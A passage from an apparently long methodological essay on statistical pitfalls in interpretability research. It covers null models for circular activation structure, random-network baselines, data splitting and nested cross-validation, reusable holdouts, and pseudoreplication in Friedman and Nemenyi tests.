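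The null model for these scores needs care because activations tend to point in roughly the same direction. Before David and Fomin subtracted the average, neighbours in the imposed order had a cosine similarity of 0.986 and neighbours in the usual order 0.979, where 1 means the same direction. Random vectors in a space this large have similarities near 0, so they would differ from the real activations for reasons unrelated to weekdays. David and Fomin kept the real averages and shuffled the day names among them, 2,000 times per order. Shuffling preserves the shared direction, the lengths and all the angles. In the two largest models, all ten orders beat this null for each of five concepts, including months and musical notes.

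For the two concepts with seven items, the p-values were at most 0.005 in Gemma-31B and 0.008 in Qwen-27B. About 5.6 of every 2,000 shuffles should reproduce the imposed ring by chance, which alone gives a p-value of roughly 0.003. A p-value of 0.008 means that about 15 of 2,000 shuffles fitted at least as well as the imposed ring, so they probably included one or two other rings.

### What a random network can already do

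A shuffled-label test also can't show whether the model learned the structure. The last token of "the 16th of January" is the name of the month, and at that token a network with random weights gives each month its own arbitrary activation vector. With thousands of dimensions available, a linear map can send these twelve vectors to any twelve points, including points in calendar order around a ring. Held-out prompts contain the same twelve names, so the map places their activations correctly too.

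If the network kept the names perfectly distinct and added no other noise, the circle would score about 4.5 on evenly spread dates. That is almost twice the 2.268 that Tiblias and colleagues found in the trained Llama model. A test that shuffles the dates among prompts would correctly reject the null hypothesis, because the activations do contain the month. But the ring would come entirely from the labels the analyst supplied. Shuffling whole months would reveal this, because a random network's activations fit any order of the months equally well.

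An analysis pipeline can find structure where none can exist. In a famous example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The input was 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

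The two findings need different remedies. The correlations were each weak and came from testing many layers and directions at once, so a correction for multiple testing should remove them. The probe's success may reflect a real association. Even random weights give different words different vectors, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to a bad review. Correcting for multiple testing doesn't remove a real association, so the analyst has to compare the trained network with random ones.

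*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes three such comparisons, each with 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The advantage did grow in the later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The others may still carry this information, but so do random ones.
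- **Places.** This test used Pythia-160m, another small model, and randomised its layers while keeping its trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

Much of what looks like a map of the world in Pythia's layers is therefore already present in the vectors for individual words.

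A network with random weights already has structure in its activations. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares which inputs different networks place close together. Two random versions of the same image model had an average overlap of 0.83 in their nearest neighbours. For language models, two random versions overlapped by 0.4 to 0.8, while a trained and a random version overlapped by 0.2 to 0.4. The structure that random versions share comes from the inputs and the architecture, and the baseline should subtract it.

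Untrained models do not show shared structure on every measure. *Perturbation* (2026) examines how effects transfer between texts in seven untrained copies of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. When the texts had no tokens in common, the copies' patterns of transfer did not significantly resemble one another (p = 0.72, from 10,000 shuffles).

An analyst also needs enough random networks to measure how much they vary. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models' activations with recordings of brain activity. On one set of recordings, models trained on simple stories scored 0.057 higher than random networks and 0.053 higher than models trained on code. The gaps are nearly equal, but the p-value was 0.018 for the first and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the second, and only the second remained significant after correction for twelve tests. The random networks evidently varied much more than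 the models trained on code, and the first comparison had only 2.3 degrees of freedom, which implies that it used very few random networks. Adding more takes little compute because they need no training.

### Choosing the null model

Random rotations, another common suggestion, can't test the circle hypothesis. Rotating the whole activation space leaves every distance unchanged, and the ridge penalty treats all directions alike, so the fitted projection rotates with the data and the stress stays the same. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because they mix neurons together.

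*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) applies a more limited version to layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The method under test divides the activations into clusters, gives each cluster its own axes, and measures how well the axes of different clusters fit together. The null keeps the activations and clusters but replaces the axes with random ones, and two measures of mismatch rise sharply. However, a ratio of the mismatch to its lower limit can shrink even when the geometry becomes less meaningful, so it is worth checking that a score gets worse when the structure is removed.

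| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among prompts | All the activations | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Labels shuffled among averages | The clusters, their angles and any shared direction | The clusters are in roughly the claimed order |
| Random network | The architecture and the input text | Training added something |
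| Trained word vectors, random layers | What the word vectors already contain | The trained layers added something |
| Random rotation of the whole space | Every distance | Nothing about shape |

Sometimes the best null is a prompt that lacks the variable being tested. Engels and colleagues found that a phrase such as "early evening" or "late evening" shifts the activation for a weekday slightly towards a neighbouring day, as if the ring also encoded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues measured the shift for exact clock times and found that it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They also found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. A shuffled-label test could have confirmed that the hour affects the angle, but it would not have revealed that the effect may have little to do with time.

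### Why beating a shuffle does not single out a shape

The wrong shape can still score far higher on real labels than on shuffled ones. Suppose the model placed its dates along a perfectly straight line, and the right answer was always the earliest of three independent dates. If an analyst fitted a circle, the regression would map the line onto part of the ring, and the circle would score about 2.0. That is twice the shuffled score of 0.995 in Llama, and slightly above the 1.927 that the real labels achieved in the same set-up. The gap between real and shuffled labels is therefore no evidence for a ring. The straight-line fit scored only 1.854, which is evidence against a perfect line because such a line should have fitted with almost no stress.

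Order alone can also produce convincing curves. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) calculated how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed over 669 votes in 2005. They used these rates as distances and replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which compresses the long ones, because the distances are most meaningful between members who vote alike. Multidimensional scaling then placed the members on two horseshoes, one for each party. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave a similar picture.

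Diaconis and colleagues showed mathematically that a left-to-right ordering is enough to produce the horseshoes, so the shape need not reflect anything more about politics. Multidimensional scaling would recover a straight line if every distance along the line were accurate. When only the short distances are accurate, the main coordinates become waves resembling sines and cosines, and plotting the first two against each other gives an arch.

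Neuroscientists have had the same problem with recordings that change smoothly over time. Shinn calls the resulting waves phantom oscillations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that such methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. An arch can appear in a plot of the calendar whenever nearby dates have similar activations and distant dates are all about equally dissimilar, and the semicircle may do better than the line for this reason alone.

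Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both circles and open curves from ordinary text. They assume that how often two months appear near each other, allowing for how common each one is, depends only on the time between them. January and March would then be as closely associated as June and August. A table of associations with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. Simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it, reproduce the largest of these. If x is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, the coordinates of the months come in pairs proportional to

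aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The first pair traces a circle, and the others add ripples to it. If the association fades exponentially over a time scale σ, then aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), so the slowest waves are the largest. For many evenly spaced dates, this formula implies that the circle accounts for at most about 61% of the variance, however cleanly the model represents the calendar.

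Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts that they form open curves. It uses the same exponential formula that Diaconis and colleagues applied to votes. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

The circle of months also survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the time of year to reconstruct it. A ring of months in a language model is thus real and learned, and it would beat both a shuffle and a random network. But a word-embedding model, which has no layers and does no reasoning, has the ring too. A claim that a language model builds the ring to reason about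 dates therefore needs word embeddings as the baseline.

The same theory may explain why the calendar scores are so close. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear map can recover position along the line from these waves, and that the error shrinks as the map uses more waves. A single rippled curve can therefore look like a circle in one projection and roughly like a line in another, in which case the candidates are partly different views of the same curve.

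An analyst can tell a ring from an arch by measuring the gap between the curve's ends. David and Fomin divided the distance between the first and last items by the typical distance between neighbours, adapting a diagnostic from Diaconis and colleagues. The ratio is about 1 for a closed ring and much larger for an open curve. It was 2.09 when they gave Gemma-31B a scrambled order of weekdays as a plain list, and 1.09 when they added that the last day is followed by the first. Naming those two days together without stating how they were related gave 2.19, so mentioning them together wasn't enough to close the ring. An analyst could apply the same test to the calendar by comparing the gap between late December and early January with the gaps between other neighbouring fortnights.

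## Keeping the data that choose apart from the data that judge

After establishing that the activations carry some structure, an analyst still has to choose one of seven shapes and usually one of 28 layers. This takes three sets of data: one to fit the projections, one to choose among the fitted candidates, and one to evaluate the winner. Scoring a fit on its own training data gives absurd results, while using the same data to choose and evaluate gives plausible results that are somewhat too good.

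### Perfect fits to training data

In ten-fold cross-validation, Tiblias and colleagues fitted each projection to about 450 activations. Each activation in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 3,072 coordinates, so the projection can match almost any target. Even if the activations were pure noise, with independent, normally distributed coordinates, the circle's training stress would be practically zero. New activations from the same source would project to points near the centre, with a squared spread only 450/(3,072 − 450 − 1), or 17%, of the target circle's, and the stress would be about 0.51.

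UKP Lab's *Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL*, a worked example for the SMDS software, shows how choosing and judging on the same data can mislead an analyst. It tests whether a model that reads images arranges hues in a circle. One dataset has 60 plain colour images and the other has 360 textured ones, and each activation has 2,048 coordinates. The analysts fitted the circle at each of 28 layers and computed its stress on the same images they had used for the fit. The last layer had the lowest stress in both datasets, at 0.000006 and 0.000001.

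These figures provide almost no evidence about colour. When a map can fit any target, the tiny remaining error comes from the ridge penalty, which matters less when activations are longer. Doubling their length cuts the stress defined earlier to about a sixteenth. Activations usually grow longer towards the end of a network, so the search may have just found the layer with the longest ones. The analysts' linear decoder also recovered the colours of its training images perfectly, but it would have recovered randomly assigned colours just as well.

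### Fit, choose, judge

With 500 activations, a three-way split could work as follows:

1. Divide the activations at random into 300 for fitting, 100 for choosing and 100 for judging.
2. Fit every combination of shape and layer on the first set.
3. Score them all on the second set and pick the best.
4. Score only that one on the third set, once, and report the result.

The winner's score in step 3 is too high on average, because the winner probably scored well partly by luck. The score in step 4 doesn't have this bias, because the judging data wasn't used to choose the winner.

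The drawback is that each set is small, and a projection fitted to fewer activations predicts less well. Tiblias and colleagues' results give some idea of how much less. In each of their 500 redrawings, they picked 500 activations with replacement, so only about 316 were distinct. In the three base models, the shape that scored best on dates under cross-validation scored roughly 0.3 lower under the redrawings, probably because the projections were fitted to fewer distinct activations.

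Cross-validation wastes less data. The analyst divides the activations into k equal folds, fits the candidate on all but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats until each fold has been held out once. The candidate's final score is the average of these scores. Tiblias and colleagues used ten folds and repeated the procedure five times, for 50 fits per candidate. Each fit uses 90% of the data, and each score is computed from the 1,225 pairwise distances among 50 held-out activations.

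But cross-validation replaces only the first two sets. UKP Lab's *SMDS by Shape Wizards*, the guide to the software, has an example that prints the shape with the highest cross-validated score as the best match. An analyst who reports that shape's score uses the same folds to choose the shape and to judge it.

Nested cross-validation adds the missing third set by placing one loop inside another:

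1. Divide the data into ten outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine, over all shapes and layers, and pick the best combination.
3. Refit that combination on all nine folds and score it on the one set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the ten scores.

With seven shapes, 28 layers and ten inner folds, this takes 10 × (196 × 10 + 1) = 19,610 fits, which is feasible because each one is a small regression. The average describes the whole procedure of trying 196 combinations and keeping the best, not any particular shape, since different outer folds can have different winners. How often each shape wins is also useful. If the circle wins in six outer folds and the discrete circle in four, the analyst should report only that the shape is a ring. The same shape winning all ten would be reassuring, although the folds are not independent.

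The colour example shows how a judging set can get used up. After picking the layer, the analysts set aside every fifth hue for testing and cross-validated three shapes on the rest. They then scored each shape on the test hues, and higher scores in this table are better.

| Images | Shape | Cross-validation | Test hues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Circle | 0.505 | 0.919 |
| Plain | Semicircle | 0.688 | 0.800 |
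| Plain | Line | 0.684 | 0.646 |
| Textured | Circle | 0.526 | 0.941 |
| Textured | Semicircle | 0.596 | 0.797 |
| Textured | Line | 0.522 | 0.692 |

The two columns may use different formulas, so only the rankings within each column are comparable. Cross-validation would have selected the semicircle both times, but UKP Lab used a composite of the test score (70%) and a measure of whether the two ends of the hue range meet (30%), which also came from the test images. The circle scored highest both times. The circle may well be right, and with three candidates the bias should be modest. But the test images had already influenced the choice of layer and then of shape, so no data remained for testing either choice. The composite also favors closed rings, which the analysts expected to find.

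### How far the best score overshoots

Suppose several candidates are equally good and each score has an independent normal error with the same standard error. The largest of seven such scores is on average 1.35 standard errors above the true value. This inflation rises to 2.74 standard errors for 196 scores (seven shapes at 28 layers) and 3.09 for 588 scores (the same shapes and layers at three token positions). It grows slowly with the number of candidates, and only slightly more than doubles between 7 scores and 588.

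Real scores are correlated, which lowers the inflation. Each error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, which raises or lowers every score together, and a part specific to that candidate. The shared part adds no inflation, because it averages to zero and doesn't affect which candidate wins. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the specific part has variance 1 − ρ, so the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

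| Scores compared | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 196 | 2.74 | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| 588 | 3.09 | 1.54 | 0.98 |

Real differences between the candidates reduce the inflation further, since a shape that is much better than the others will be chosen without any luck. The inflation is therefore worst among candidates that are nearly equal, such as the circle and the discrete circle, or layers 14 and 15.

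Picking the highest score can also favour some types of shape over others, because a type tested in three versions gets three chances at a lucky score. In UKP Lab's *Hour Manifold Discovery Experiment*, which looks for the shape of the 24-hour day in GPT-2, the sixteen candidates include three figures of eight but only one semicircle. The same problem arises if an analyst searches all 28 layers of a model for a favourite shape but only a few layers for its rivals.

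Tiblias and colleagues plot each shape at its "best-scoring layer", which they found with a 50/50 split between training and test data. They don't describe a third set for judging that layer, so its score is probably somewhat too high. This hardly matters for dates, where the real labels beat the shuffled ones by 0.9 or more. But for clock times in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the lead was only 0.066. That model has 36 layers, and if all were equally good and independent, the best would score about 2.1 standard errors too high. If the real labels were used to pick the layer for both the real and shuffled runs, a standard error of about 0.031 per layer would be enough to produce the whole lead, or about 0.062 if the correlation between layers were 0.75.

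The position of the best layer is also uncertain. For the two-dimensional arrangement of durations and starting dates, the best layer was 20 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but 2 in the Qwen and Gemma models. This difference could be real, but when many layers have similar scores, chance largely determines which one scores highest. Repeating the choice on several random splits would show whether the same layers consistently score best.

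### What to hold out

A random split often puts nearly identical prompts in both the training and held-out sets. Tiblias and colleagues generated 1,992 prompts from 365 dates and used at most 500 activations. If the correct answers were spread evenly over the year, about 71% of the held-out prompts would share their exact date with one of the 450 training prompts, and about 98% would be within a day of one. A projection could therefore score well just by memorising where each date belongs.

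At the last token of the date, all twelve month names occur on both sides of the split. This overlap would let a random network score about 4.5 there.

Withholding whole months would help show whether the model really places them along a ring. Suppose the analyst fits the circle to eight months and scores it on January, April, July and October. If the vectors for the twelve names are unrelated and equally long, the map sends all four withheld months to the centre of the ring, so the stress is 1 and the score falls from 4.5 to 0. If the model does place the months along a ring, the four should land near their proper gaps. Success would support the claim that the curve continues between the months used to fit it, which no random split can support.

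Stress uses only the distances between held-out points. If the analyst withheld July alone, every distance would be between two dates in July, and the score would not show where July lies on the ring. The analyst should therefore withhold several months spread over the year, or also measure the distances from the withheld points to the training months.

December and January may be the most revealing months to withhold together. On a closed ring, they should land side by side between November and February, while on an open curve they are more likely to land apart. By contrast, each test hue in the colour example lies only 6 degrees from the nearest training hues in the smaller dataset and 1 degree in the larger one, so a good score there shows only that the fit can interpolate across very small gaps.

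Sharing labels between training and test data matters even more when there are few distinct labels. In the GPT-2 example, UKP Lab fixed the layer in advance, so searching layers could not inflate the scores. But each dataset has 240 sentences, ten for each hour, so five random folds will almost always leave every hour in the training data. If the sentences form 24 distinct clusters, a linear map from GPT-2's 768 dimensions can send those clusters to any 24 points. The candidate trefoil knot could then score about as well as the circle. Withholding whole hours from training would put the knot at a disadvantage.

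An analyst can hold out wordings too. The sentences about hours use four formats, including "3pm" and "15:00", so the analyst could fit on three and score on the fourth. The duration prompts of Tiblias and colleagues word some durations in two ways, such as "12 months" and "1 year", or "7 days" and "1 week". Fitting a projection to one wording and scoring it on the other would test whether the model places durations by their length or by their wording.

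| Held out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | The shape predicts new prompts with the same template and mostly the same dates |
| Months spread over the year | The curve fills its own gaps |
| All durations above one year | The curve continues past the range used to fit it |
| A wording or template | The shape does not depend on one way of phrasing the question |
| A concept | Settings chosen for one concept also work for another |
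| A model | The same shape fits well in another model |

In the last two rows, the analyst has to fit a new projection, because one fitted to weekdays can't be expected to place months correctly, and one model's coordinates don't correspond to another's. The analyst carries over only the choice of shape, score and settings.

Whatever the split, closely related prompts belong on the same side. If one sentence appears seven times, once for each day of the week, all seven versions should stay together. Any step that learns from the data, such as computing averages to subtract, should use only the training side.

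### Consulting the held-out data repeatedly

A judging set is untouched only the first time it is used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and split them into equal training and held-out halves. A simulated analyst found attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those that also correlated with the same sign in the held-out half, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

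Checking each attribute against the held-out half lets the noise in that half influence the classifier. The same thing happens when an analyst looks at the held-out stress, changes the ridge penalty, looks again, and drops a troublesome template. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to select the attributes and to validate the result.

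They propose a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For any quantity between 0 and 1 that the analyst wants to average over the data, it does the following:

1. Compute the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
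3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In the pure-noise experiment, this prevented the overfitting, but it makes answers less precise, since each can be off by about the threshold. It also requires a lot of data. For 196 questions, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 1.5 million held-out points, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's constants for direct use, and their own experiments used 10,000 points, but that is still 200 times the 50 in one of the calendar folds.

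Thresholdout also doesn't work well with SMDS. Training stress is close to zero for every shape, so the gap between training and holdout stress would exceed the threshold on almost every question and use up the budget. The analyst could avoid this by using a cross-validated score instead of the training average, which the theory allows. The published guarantee also doesn't directly cover stress, because stress is a ratio of sums over pairs of points, not an average over points.

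SparseValidate, a second algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, does cover it. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the circle beats the semicircle by at least 0.1 on the held-out data, but must limit the number of questions and "yes" answers in advance. With 196 questions and a stop after the first "yes", the chance of a false "yes" on any one question can rise up to about 200-fold, or about 19,000-fold if the analyst allows two. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes a method that gives only yes-or-no answers, intended for confirming hypotheses formed on separate data.

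Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tackle the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder works like this:

1. Keep the best score published so far.
2. Score each new entry on the held-out data.
3. If it beats the published score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
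4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.

A second version requires the new entry to win by one standard error of the difference between the two entries, rather than by a preset margin. That threshold corresponds to a significance level of roughly 0.15.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the analyst submits four of the calendar shapes in the order line (1.854), semicircle (2.146), discrete circle (2.211) and circle (2.268). The published scores would be 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.2, because the circle doesn't beat 2.2 by 0.1. If the analyst submitted the circle before the discrete circle, the circle would take the lead with 2.3. Whichever of the two circles came first would stay in the lead, which is a reasonable way to treat a near-tie. But the Ladder doesn't publish the scores of entries that fail to improve on the lead by the margin, so it can't fully rank the seven shapes.

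Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack in which an entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined entry does no better than guessing on new data. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 labels, its apparent accuracy kept rising with the number of submissions, but under the Ladder the bias stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard gave almost the same ranking because little overfitting had occurred. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best already effectively follow the Ladder.

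The Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Several analysts who each run a Ladder on the same prompts and share their results would face the same increase in required data.

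For the calendar, it's usually easier to generate new prompts from the template. These methods are more useful when the data are hard to replace, as with a public benchmark or a concept that has only seven values.

### What a held-out score certifies

A good score on untouched data shows that the fitted shape predicts distances for new inputs from the same source. For Tiblias and colleagues, that source is prompts that the model answered correctly, written from one template per task. The score does not show that the shape is the true one, since a circle can predict distances fairly well even when the points lie on a line. It also does not show that the model uses the shape, which takes an intervention to establish.

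A held-out score also can't reveal a mistake that affects all the data alike. In the GPT-2 example, the code takes the activation at the first token that contains "am", "pm", "clock" or a similar time marker. But the name "William" contains "am", and so do "exam" and "program", which appear in two of the 40 actions. In about 7% of the sentences, the code therefore takes the activation at a token before the hour. The largest activation value is 2,875.865 in all five datasets, which would be expected if it came from the same first word each time. In the "3 o'clock in the afternoon" format, the code stops at "clock", before the words that distinguish afternoon from morning, so 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. look the same. Both faults occur in the training and held-out sentences.

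## Ranking the candidates and testing the differences

On dates, the circle beat the semicircle by 0.122 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This lead might not recur on new prompts or in another model, even if the estimate is fair for one set of prompts. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when they compare several algorithms on several datasets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether the candidates differ at all, and then using a follow-up test such as Nemenyi's to find which ones differ. Tiblias and colleagues used this pair of tests to compare their seven shapes.

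### The Friedman test

Both tests use each candidate's rank within a block (one unit of observation, such as a model) instead of its score. This makes models comparable even if every shape fits much better in some than in others. On dates, the circle scored 2.860 in one model and only 1.862 in another, but it ranked first in both. Ranks also limit the influence of extreme scores and don't require normally distributed data. But they ignore the size of a lead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the semicircle ranked second, 0.003 ahead of the discrete circle, and this gap counts as much as the circle's lead of 0.175 over the semicircle.

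Tiblias and colleagues published average scores over 500 redrawings for seven models. They didn't publish a test with each model as one block, but their scores are enough to calculate one. These are the ranks for dates, with "I" marking the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Shape | Llama 8B-I | Llama 3B-I | Llama 3B | Qwen-I | Qwen | Gemma-I | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
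| Circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Semicircle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| Log semicircle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.43 |
| Discrete circle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.71 |
| Line | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.57 |
| Log line | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Cluster | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |

If all the shapes fitted equally well, every average would be close to 4. The Friedman statistic measures how far the averages spread out from there. For k shapes, N blocks and average ranks Rⱼ, it is

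χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Here the squared averages sum to 137.67, so χ² = 1.5 × (137.67 − 112) = 38.5. The largest possible value is N(k − 1) = 42, which occurs only if the shapes rank in the same order for every model.

Iman and Davenport found this statistic too conservative and proposed a better one:

F = (N − 1)χ²/(N(k − 1) − χ²)

For dates, F is 6 × 38.5/(42 − 38.5), or about 66, well above the 0.05 significance threshold of about 2.4 for 6 and 36 degrees of freedom. The seven shapes clearly don't fit equally well. This is a weak conclusion, though, because the cluster came last and the log line second to last in every model, which alone would produce a significant result.

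### The critical difference and its diagram

The Nemenyi test compares all 21 pairs of shapes. Two shapes differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The multiplier q, which adjusts for the number of pairs, is 2.949 for seven candidates at the 0.05 level. With seven models, the critical difference is 2.949 × √(56/42), or 3.41. The circle therefore ranks significantly higher than the line, the log line and the cluster. Its leads over the semicircle, the log semicircle and the discrete circle are not significant, even though the circle came first in every model.

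Analysts usually show the result in a critical difference diagram, which places the candidates along a scale of average ranks. A horizontal bar joins each group whose ranks span less than the critical difference. For dates, one bar would run from the circle to the discrete circle and another from the semicircle to the line. The semicircle is under both bars, but it can't perform the same as both the circle and the line if those two differ, so a bar means only that the data are insufficient to separate the shapes under it. Demšar makes the same point about a decision-tree algorithm that fell between a better and a worse group.

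Sometimes the Friedman test is significant but the Nemenyi test doesn't show which candidates differ. Demšar ranked four versions of a decision-tree algorithm on 14 datasets, and the Friedman test was significant. But the best and worst versions differed by only 1.18 in average rank, less than the Nemenyi test's critical difference of 1.25.

The Nemenyi test also needs many blocks to distinguish shapes with adjacent ranks. If one shape always came first and another always came second, their average ranks would differ by exactly 1. With seven candidates, that difference is significant only if there are at least 82 blocks. The semicircle's average rank of 2.29 makes significance slightly easier to reach, but that would still require 50 models with the same pattern.

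### Folds and redrawings as blocks

Tiblias and colleagues reached a much firmer conclusion. Their 50 cross-validation fits per shape left roughly the top two to four shapes tied, depending on the task. To break the ties, they scored each shape on the activations left out of each of the 500 redrawings, then ran the same two tests. On each task, one shape did significantly better than all the others, except on the task about cold and warm months, where most of the shapes are equivalent.

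They don't state how many blocks each test had. But they grouped the results by task and model before testing, so the blocks within each group must have been folds or redrawings. Their diagrams then combine the redrawings from all seven models. A test that used the seven models as its blocks could not have separated the circle from the semicircle on dates.

The number of blocks makes an enormous difference:

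| Blocks | N | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 3.41 |
| Cross-validation fits for one model | 50 | 1.27 |
| Redrawings for one model | 500 | 0.40 |
| Redrawings for all seven models | 3,500 | 0.15 |

With 50 blocks, the test can't separate a shape that always ranks first from one that always ranks second, no matter how large the gap in their scores, but with 500 blocks it can. This may be the main reason cross-validation left ties and the redrawings broke them. However, the 500 redrawings used the same prompts and the same model as the 50 fits. If an analyst can shrink the critical difference just by running more redrawings of the same data, they can separate almost any two shapes.

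Statisticians call this pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent observations. Suppose two shapes fit dates equally well in general, but the 500 activations in the sample happen to favour one slightly, so that it wins 58% of redrawings. A sign test, which treats each redrawing as a coin toss, gives a p-value of about 0.3 for 29 wins in 50 redrawings, but about 0.0004 for 290 wins in 500. The extra redrawings measure the shape's advantage in this sample more precisely, but they can't show whether that advantage is due to chance in how the sample was drawn.

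Demšar warned against treating repeated splits of a dataset as independent observations. In the procedure he recommends, the sample size is the number of datasets, and the repeated splits are used only to get one reliable score for each dataset. Some versions of the Friedman test accept several observations per block, but they require those observations to be independent, and observations from overlapping training sets are not. Demšar knew of no test that accounted for the overlap.

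The redrawings are still useful for measuring stability. If the circle ranks first in almost all of them, its ranking doesn't depend on a few odd prompts. This supports the conclusion Tiblias and colleagues draw from their two analyses, that the choice of shape is robust to how the data are split. But the redrawings don't justify a p-value for the claim that the circle is the best shape for dates in language models generally, or even on a new set of prompts.

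The software from UKP Lab makes this mistake easy to repeat. Its statistical validation function reruns cross-validation on one set of activations (ten times in the example) and applies the Friedman and Nemenyi tests to the results. The instructions present this as a way to tell whether one shape is statistically better than another. More repeats make significance easier to reach without adding any data.

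### How much pseudoreplication can inflate significance

In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) measured the problem in GPT-2 small. The experiment used three kinds of prompts, 15 of each, meant to cause different kinds of mistakes: nearly empty ones such as "It is", ambiguous ones such as "The bank announced record levels of", and strings of rare technical terms. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, which gave about 900 activations per kind. Activations within one continuation resemble each other, so Korun also averaged them within each continuation and ran the tests on the resulting 15 values per kind.

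Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. One measure was how closely each activation aligned with its nearest cluster of activations. On this measure, ambiguous and technical prompts differed significantly in 80% of runs when each token counted separately, but in only 5% when each prompt counted once. Across the comparisons, significant results were 4 to 16 times as frequent when counting tokens rather than prompts.

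These ratios describe how often results were significant, not how large the effects were, although Korun sometimes calls them inflated effects. The 16-fold figure is imprecise because it compares 16 significant runs with one. Some of the lost results may have been real effects that 15 prompts were too few to detect.

A simple calculation predicts inflation of this size. If each block contains m measurements and any two of them have correlation ρ, the block is equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With 60 tokens per continuation and a correlation of only 0.1, each continuation is equivalent to about 8.7 independent tokens, so 900 tokens are equivalent to about 130. A test at the 0.05 level that treats all 900 as independent would give false positives about 46% of the time instead of 5%. Longer continuations would hardly help, because a block with this correlation can never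 be equivalent to more than ten independent measurements.

The 20 runs have a similar limitation because they all used the same 45 prompts. Korun found that technical prompts produced the shortest activations in 19 of the runs, and takes this as confirmation that the type of prompt causes the difference. But if the 15 technical prompts happened to be unusual in some other way, the same result would recur. The runs show that the result doesn't depend on the random seed, just as the redrawings of the calendar data show that the ranking doesn't depend on a few prompts.

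### Correcting for overlapping training sets

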